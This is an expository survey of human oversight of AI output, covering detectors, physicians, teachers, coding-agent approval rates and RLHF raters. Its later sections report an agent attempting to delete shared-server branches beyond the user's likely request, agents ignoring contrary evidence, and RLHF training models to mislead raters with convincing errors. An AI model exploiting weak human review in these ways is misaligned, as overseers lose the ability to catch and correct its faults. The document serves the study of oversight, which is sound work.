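Average false-alarm rates may also hide unfairness between groups. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026), an exploratory case study, examines why detectors flag genuine academic prose by second-language writers. It starts from the premise that these writers rely on recurrent phrases, which make their text more predictable, and that detectors treat predictability as a sign of machine writing. A detector could meet its cap on false alarms for students overall but exceed it for those writing in a second language.

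### Models released in 2026

Among the experiments with human readers that name their models, the newest model was o1-pro, and none used a model released in 2026. How well people recognise the writing of current models is therefore unknown. The recognition rates for GPT-4o could be too high or too low for newer models. Their writing may lack the habits that frequent users had learned to spot, but many more people have now had years to learn to spot them.

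Research on conversation suggests that people may notice little when a system is told to seem human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), participants talked to a person and an AI system at the same time and had to say which was which. With suitable prompts, three systems passed as the human at least half the time. Participants could ask whatever they liked, which readers of a finished text cannot do, but the conversations were short.

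More recently, the research group Epoch AI tested the versions of AI-text detectors available in June 2026. The Decoder reports that the detectors missed at most 0.7% of plain machine text, and that Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of 495 human passages. OriginalityAI wrongly flagged 19. When the language models had samples of an author's writing to imitate, Pangram missed 10.1% of the results and GPTZero missed 10.8%.

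General-purpose models can now detect machine-written text as well as these specialised products. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and a simple prompt, with no special training or web search. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram each detected 97% of wholly machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the comparison doesn't favour its product, since the general models did as well and also explained their verdicts.

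The same study shows that text from 2026 models still has recognisable habits. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, including several released that year. Explanations from Opus 5.5 and other models mention GPT's hedged claims, Claude's quiet endings and Gemini's stock names for invented people. A human reader could in principle learn to notice these habits, as Russell's readers did with earlier models.

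Mixed authorship remains harder to detect. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the models tested, recognised the machine's part in 81% of cases, against 96.5% for wholly machine-written texts. Some of these documents had barely changed. In the lightest version of one dataset, the model had altered a median of 2% of the words. Overlooking such light editing matters little, but a manuscript that is almost entirely a person's work can still contain a paragraph pasted from a chatbot, with an invented reference in it.

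## Doctors and teachers checking machine advice

In experiments, doctors and teachers also let through many faults in AI advice about their own fields, including some that are easy to see. Doctors who check an AI system's advice usually know that a machine produced it, and they know the subject, so their job should be easier than that of a referee with an unfamiliar reference list or a marker who doesn't suspect that a chatbot wrote the essay.

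### A gorilla in a lung scan

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while focusing on something else. In a famous demonstration, people count basketball passes in a video, and about half miss a woman in a gorilla suit walking through the game. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, tested whether experts doing their own work would also miss a gorilla.

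Researchers asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of the lungs for nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. The last of the five scans contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out as the radiologist scrolled. Afterwards, 20 of the 24 (83%) said they had not seen it. All 20 saw it when the researchers pointed it out. Eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it, so searching too little of the image can't explain why those 12 missed it.

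With so few radiologists, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 95%. Nobody had asked them to look for a gorilla, and missing one would not harm a patient. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on the effect in radiology, some of which used findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. A physician checking an AI draft for one kind of mistake could similarly look straight at another kind without noticing it.

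The usual evidence for inattentional blindness is that people say they noticed nothing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that answer is accurate, in five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared with the cross. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of these people chose correctly, against 50% expected from guessing.

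In some later experiments, researchers also questioned people who were shown no extra object, which gave a false-alarm rate. In the largest of these, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often squares bounced off the edges. Of the people shown the shape, 71% said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those shown no shape. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.01 and a criterion (c) of 0.45, so people were somewhat reluctant to say yes. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have reported about 84% of the shapes, but false alarms would have risen to about 16%.

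People who denied noticing the shape took in very little of it. Their sensitivity was 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its form, or about 52% and 55% correct for someone with no bias, and they could not tell which side it was on. These results are for groups, so they cannot show that any particular person partly saw the shape. Some of the 20 radiologists may have registered something odd in the scan, but an impression that faint would be of little use unless somebody asked them about it.

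### Following wrong suggestions

The gorilla study involved no machine advice. Such advice adds the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less for evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis. The bias can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion or overlook something the machine failed to flag.

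Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

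The radiologists trusted the wrong suggestions too much, but they also rejected some correct ones. If these percentages apply to the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions, the least experienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time overall and the most experienced about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time.

A smaller study compared the same readers with and without AI prompts to test what happens when the AI misses a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service each interpreted 60 examinations both ways. On the cancers that the AI had missed, Sánchez reports, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

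### AI-drafted messages to patients

Many health systems now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a physician reviews before sending. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They had 20 primary care physicians edit 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulation. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes, four of the drafts contained errors:

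- a misspelt medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error.

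Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the faulty drafts without edits. Since 65% to 75% missed each error, between 20% and 40% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Some may have noticed the problem but not fixed it fully. Others presumably improved the wording of a reply whose medical advice was wrong. Requiring physicians to edit every draft would not have prevented these mistakes.

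Biro's physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to look wrong, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). AI judges were worse at catching omissions in the paper's own experiments, where eight designs of AI judge compared pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one flawed. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% of the time when information was missing, where guessing would give 50%.

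The physicians' result is less precise. The 20 physicians each reviewed two errors of each kind, which gave only 40 chances to catch each kind, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

Automation bias is a more plausible explanation for the missed errors than declining vigilance, since 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance declined because most drafts were sound, but that seems unlikely over 18 short messages that stay on the screen. The prevalence effect probably explains little either, since 22% of the drafts were faulty. However, some physicians might have overlooked the blood clot on their own, and no comparison group wrote replies without drafts, so the study doesn't show how much of the review's failure the AI caused.

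### Physicians trained in the use of AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that varied whether the AI advice was sound. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

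Half of the physicians received the model's own recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with partly flawed advice did so in 76.1%. The 76.1% includes the three cases where the advice was sound. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

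No group in the trial worked without AI, so the result doesn't show that wrong advice made participants worse than they would have been alone. Part of the difference may be the loss of good advice. The trial also doesn't show that the course was useless, since every participant had taken it. Other evidence does suggest that bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its unassisted level.

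Experience may offer some protection, as it did in the mammogram experiment. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of that improvement disappeared when the models' answers were biased. The people who benefit most from good advice may therefore also be the most vulnerable to bad advice.

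People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Researchers need this kind of comparison to show that people defer to machines in particular.

### Harsh marks and lenient marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made such a comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work, with five answers already marked as correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an AI system. They also varied the number of correct answers, so that some teachers saw work that deserved 8, making the suggestion too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, making it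 too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place had a gap of 3 points.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, mark attributed to a colleague | Average gap, mark attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from AI. The average difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and locations, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. That is equivalent to ten more teachers in every 100 leaving the mark at 5 instead of raising it to 8.

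When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. The plausible range runs from a gap 0.63 points smaller with the AI label to one 0.41 points larger, so the label could still have had an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when both groups were analysed together, the effect of the label differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

In this experiment, the AI label made teachers correct a wrong mark less only when the mark was too harsh. If teachers had simply deferred to machines, the label should have had the same effect on marks that were too lenient. The label also mattered less than the suggested mark itself, which pulled teachers away from the fair mark regardless of who they were told had suggested it. On average, teachers left a larger error when the suggestion was too lenient, perhaps because they were unwilling to lower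 a student's mark, which would have nothing to do with AI.

Why harshness helps the AI is less clear. Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, says people take strictness as a sign of competence. In the study's statistical analysis, most of the effect is explained by teachers seeing the AI as more able. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both situations, although the difference was smaller for harsh marks. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

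The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The school presents this as a warning about early adopters, but Goulas and colleagues are more careful in the paper because the uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

Experts also reject good advice from machines. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even when told that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access did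 not simply copy the model, and may have ignored its good suggestions or failed to ask for them.

### Is it reasonable to accept the advice?

Checking takes time, and most AI advice may be good. A physician who accepts it without much scrutiny might be making a sensible trade. A check is worth making when

p × h × L > C

where p is the share of advice that is faulty, h is the chance that a check catches a fault, L is the harm done by a fault that gets through, and C is the cost of the check, measured in the same units as the harm.

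Suppose one draft in 100 is faulty, a check takes two minutes, and reviewers catch a third of the faults, as Biro's physicians did. Catching one fault then takes 300 checks, or ten hours. That is far too long for a spelling mistake that a pharmacist would correct anyway, but most people would think it worthwhile for an error about a child with ketoacidosis. A physician who wanted to save time sensibly would therefore check messages that describe dangerous symptoms most carefully. Biro's physicians don't seem to have done that, since only five of the 20 caught the ketoacidosis error, and no other error was missed more often.

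The case for relying on AI is much stronger in breast screening. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, described by Sánchez, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the image-reading workload by 44%. AI can mislead readers on the cancers it misses and still help them overall. Suppose it misses 10% of cancers and, as in the British study, readers' hit rate on those falls by 32 percentage points. That lowers their overall hit rate by 3.2 points. A gain of 3.6 points on the other 90% would make up for the loss. Poor performance on the AI's errors therefore doesn't by itself show that people rely on it too much.

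Sánchez suggests that AI helps in screening because the machine points to a spot on the image, which the reader can inspect quickly. By contrast, checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. This fits the idea that they are saving effort, but deferring more is only sensible if the advice is good.

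Users who assume their software is usually right often can't tell whether it is. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before an independent evaluation tested it. The evaluation found that the model missed two thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall error rate hard to notice.

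Relying on AI saves effort now but may also make people less reliable at checking later. Sánchez describes a study of experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The drop may reflect lost skill, but other changes over those months could also explain it.

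Workers may have an incentive to skip checking AI advice even when it is poor. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saves. It also cites March 2026 research on service workers, which found that they neglected to check AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. These workers may be acting sensibly from their own point of view, even though customers have to deal with the errors.

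#### Measurements that would tell them apart

The share of advice people accept doesn't show whether they are biased or sensibly saving effort, since someone who accepts 95% of it may be relying on it too much or too little. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that research on AI in medicine should look beyond trust, reliance and acceptance. Several other measurements would help distinguish bias from sensible effort-saving.

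| What to measure | If people are saving effort sensibly | If they are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without advice, on a realistic mix of cases | Any loss of accuracy is small and worth the time saved | Losses outweigh the time saved |
| Checking when errors become more common or more harmful | People check more | Checking changes little |
| Acceptance of wrong advice when checking is nearly free | Rare | Still common |
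| Acceptance of the same advice from a person and from AI | Differs only if people have reason to think one more reliable | Differs without such a reason |

Researchers would also need to record what people look at and for how long, because someone who never opened the patient's record has failed in a different way from someone who read it and still agreed with the AI. Comparing each person's final answer with the one they gave before seeing the advice would show how much the advice changed their mind.

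The teachers' experiment covers the last two rows of the table. Teachers could see that 5 was wrong just by counting the correct answers, yet the average gap remained well above zero. Saving effort also can't easily explain why the label mattered for harsh marks. Counting takes equally long whoever gave the mark, and teachers considered the AI less able. But the teachers had little reason to try hard, since the result affected no real student and the reward for completing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity, so some may not have bothered to count.

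## Programmers overseeing coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents also check a machine's work, but this machine takes actions as well as giving advice. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run commands. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. To fix a bug, it might search for the relevant file, change a few lines, run some tests, read the error message and try again.

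A person can check a coding agent's work at two points. While the agent is working, the software can pause for approval before an action. Approval has to come first for a command that does its damage at once, such as deleting a database. When the agent finishes, the programmer decides whether to accept the code. There is still time then to review code that miscalculates refunds, because it does no harm until somebody uses it.

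### Approving actions as they come up

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked its user to approve every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic thinks a rate that high means many users are approving requests by reflex.

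The approval rate alone can't show whether programmers review requests carefully. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those and approve the other 99%, a higher rate than real users have. A user who refused 30 requests at random would approve 97% and let through nearly all the dangerous ones. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and many concern edits that the programmer can inspect and undo later, so it makes sense to approve those quickly.

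Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more critically. But a plan contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for another draft.

Planted errors provide much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

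They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own code. Anthropic published the result while promoting an automated check to replace the requests. Still, the figure is so low that even if it doubled, they would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

The result does not include a false-alarm rate. If the testers refused ordinary requests as often as Claude Code's users do (3%), their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 and their criterion (c) about 1.5, a strong reluctance to refuse. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 65% of the dangerous commands but also refused 35% of the ordinary ones, too many for most people to get any work done.

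Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The drop resembles the prevalence effect, since by then the testers had seen dozens of safe requests in a row. However, testers who click quickly get through more requests, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

#### Experienced users

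By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for permission, and many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that users still see.

Experienced users are more likely to approve an agent's actions automatically. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, use of automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750. Some of this rise may come from people adjusting a cautious default setting to their taste, a caveat that The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces.

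Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newer users. According to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a repost of the main findings, experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed. That is plausible, but the data don't show when users should have interrupted. Once users turn off approval requests, they can stop the agent only by interrupting it.

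*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the person who approves an action is also the person who wants the job done. To judge a request properly, she has to remember the agent's plan and past actions, and foresee what the command will do. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on her own machine. At a glance, the command would have looked roughly like what she had asked for.

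### Accepting the finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* examines the second kind of check in unusual detail. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. For each task, they asked an agent to write one function, then decided whether to hand it over. In each round, one function was correct, one was visibly broken and one had a hidden defect. The visibly broken function failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. The function with the hidden defect passed the check.

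Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the automatic check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

In 71 tasks with a hidden defect and a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28 defects (39%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, of 71 |
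|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check, at least one of them by reading the code.

The biggest loss comes between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In one task, the agent had to add up each member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The faulty code ignored refunds, so if a member paid $50 and got $50 back, it would return 50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example could miss this error, and so could a sensible test with a cancelled charge. The participant had to think of testing a refund.

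Participants fixed this defect most often, in 9 of 12 tasks. They fixed only 1 of 12 in a task about merging overlapping class times, where the code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one that ended at 10:00 and another that began at 10:00. The code would have given the right answer in a test with two classes an hour apart, or two that clearly overlapped.

For 34 of the 43 unfixed defects, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. For another five, the revealing result was on the screen but the participant did not see what it meant, rather like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla. Participants recognised the last four defects but failed to fix them.

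More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, perhaps because a person can learn to use an agent well without learning where code tends to break.

### Confidence and other signs of checking

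Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they had left the defect unfixed. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. Average confidence was 4.08 for the class-times task, which almost everyone failed.

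Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have worked somewhat better. The sixteen who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave the ratings afterwards, and finding a bug may have made them feel more thorough. The ratings were also useless for comparing people, since those who generally rated themselves higher did not check more.

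Tasks in which participants caught the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the rest. Part of the difference must be the time spent repairing the code, so the figures don't show that participants who missed the defect would have caught it with five more minutes.

Participants who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing than those who didn't (62% against 43%). They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed. An employer who monitored keystrokes to see which reviewers were working hardest could easily pick the wrong ones.

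### Learning that the agent had failed

Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. They made extra checks in roughly 92% of tasks in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 31% of tasks in the first round and 54% in the second. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

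In lie-detection experiments, a warning mostly makes people doubt truths and lies alike. Greater suspicion alone can't explain the improvement here, because participants still had to find the bug to fix it. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since no comparison group did the second round without seeing its first-round results. Programmers rarely get feedback this quickly on code they have accepted, so the first-round figure may be closer to ordinary work.

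The researchers also expected a visible failure to make participants more careful with the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may be enough to undo the effect of a failure, though these results don't establish that.

But those 11 tasks came from only six people, and even if the tasks were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 40%. The 9% is also suspiciously low, because participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before a visible failure and should have returned to about that rate if their extra care had only worn off. Either a correct task made them less careful than they were at the start, or the low rate was due to chance. If the true rate were 39%, a result of 1 in 11 or worse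 would occur about 3% of the time.

Overall, participants did about as well after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). The researchers call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive, which seems about right.

### Shortcuts that working developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents at work. The developers do much of their oversight before the agent writes anything. They list actions it must never take, draft a plan with it, and break the work into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watch it work, and most look at its reasoning only if something goes wrong.

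When they review the finished code, they rely on four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did
- treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct
- skimming the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes
- trusting the agent when the subject is unfamiliar

The laboratory experiment shows what can happen when the second shortcut fails, since all the code with hidden defects passed the automatic check. It can't show how often the shortcut fails at work, where a mature project may have thousands of tests. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people could stop reading code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. But somebody would still have to think of testing a refund, and an agent that has misunderstood refunds may well write tests with the same misunderstanding.

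The last shortcut is automation bias, though sometimes the developer has little choice. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the code "looked legit". Another developer gives the same request to two agents and trusts the result more if they agree. This helps if the agents make different mistakes, but two models trained on similar code may make the same ones, as readers who rely on the same misleading cue do.

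Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Their interviewees also seem to put in more effort when the stakes are higher. One lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Another reads and approves every line of serious software, because colleagues rely on that developer to know exactly how it works.

Interviews record what people say they do and don't measure how many faults they miss. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when agents were handling smaller tasks. But researchers have also seen careful checking when watching people work. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 16 participants let an AI write their code, and 11 of them spent the checking stage going through it by hand.

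### The strain of checking

Developers have a good reason to take shortcuts, because checking is tiring. A practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) is accountable for the results, so has to go through them line by line, and feels that AI has made the work harder. Reviewing somebody else's code also takes longer than reviewing one's own. One of Dhanorkar's developers spent quite a while working out where to change a font size. Each time the agent fixes a fault, the developer may have to review everything again, in case the fix changed something else.

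Experiments disagree about whether AI reduces programmers' workload overall. Guangrui Fan and colleagues gave 60 people three Python tasks, with or without an AI assistant. According to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of the study, those using AI reported a lower workload, finished faster and wrote more correct code. But stress and fatigue grew from task to task, and the effort of checking explained part of the increase. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help increased the mental load of people trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience.

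The difference probably lies in the tasks. An assistant that writes code takes over part of the programmer's job, but a programmer who uses one to understand code still has to understand it herself, and must also compare the assistant's explanation with her own reading.

Fan's measure of the checking burden combines failures, rewritten code, pauses, switches between activities and the time before the code first ran. It counts pauses as a burden, but in *Looks Fine to Me* the participants who caught hidden defects spent less of their time typing. Slow reading may both tire people and help them find bugs, so a tool that made checking feel effortless might do so by removing the reading that finds them.

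Agents also change how developers divide their time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers over time and found that checking became a larger part of their work relative to writing code. It did not find that they reviewed more code. If an agent lets a team produce twice as much code and the team reviews the same amount, the share of code that gets reviewed falls by half.

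### From one function to a whole project

The great advantage of short laboratory tasks is that researchers know where the defect is, so they can tell a programmer who never tested refunds from one who tested them and misread the result. In a real project, both would have approved a bug that somebody might find months later, if at all.

The 39% is much less informative because it averages six defects that the researchers chose, with rates from 8% to 75%, and six others could have given a very different figure. It is also unclear whether programmers at work would do better or worse. They might do better because they know their own code, colleagues may review it too, and they could have to spend a weekend fixing a serious mistake. One participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. They might do worse because real requirements are often unwritten, whereas each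 task came with a complete list of requirements for a single function. Four of the six tasks also began with faulty code, and if faults are rarer at work, the prevalence effect could make programmers less likely to find them.

In long projects, a fault can also occur well before its first visible symptom. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model examine the complete logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions rather than writing software. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the typical delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it.

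A human reviewer might have noticed that evidence, but only by reading the log. The developers in Dhanorkar's study mostly skip the log and look at the final output. This does little harm when the output is a single function, because all of it fits on a screen. But after an agent has worked for several hours, the bad decision may be thousands of lines back, and everything built on it may look consistent.

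## Human raters in AI training and the problem of judging stronger models

AI companies pay people to judge a model's output during training. If these raters miss a fault, the model can learn to repeat it for all its users, whereas a programmer who accepts faulty code passes the fault on only to the users of one program.

### From ratings to a trained model

The best-known way of training on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

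1. A language model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict what raters will pick. It gives each answer a score.
3. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers need the reward model because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer in the third step. The usual formula connecting scores with raters' choices is

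P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. If raters cannot tell that a confident answer is wrong and prefer it to a hesitant correct one 88% of the time, the reward model will learn to score the wrong answer about two points higher, and the third step will make answers like it more common.

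### How missed faults accumulate

Suppose a model's output contains two kinds of fault, 100 of each. Raters catch 90% of one kind and 20% of the other, and training removes whatever they catch.

| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-see faults | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Hard-to-see faults | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Share that are hard to see | 50% | 89% | 98% |
| Raters' hit rate on what is left | 55% | 28% | 21% |

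The model has improved a lot, with faults falling from 200 to 65. The raters are as skilled and careful as before, but their hit rate has fallen by more than half. Anyone who judges the model by the kinds of fault that are easy to see will overestimate its improvement.

Faults that everybody can see sometimes get into a model, but they don't last as long as faults that are much harder to notice, such as an invented statistic in a fluent paragraph. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that employees testing GPT-5.5 noticed the goblins immediately. The company removed the reward signal and filtered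 the training data.

The table assumes that training only removes faults. It could also add hard-to-see faults, if answers containing them win more approval than honest ones.

### Testing whether training makes errors convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of this with human raters. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether they were judging the model from before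 or after training.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, and the other from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

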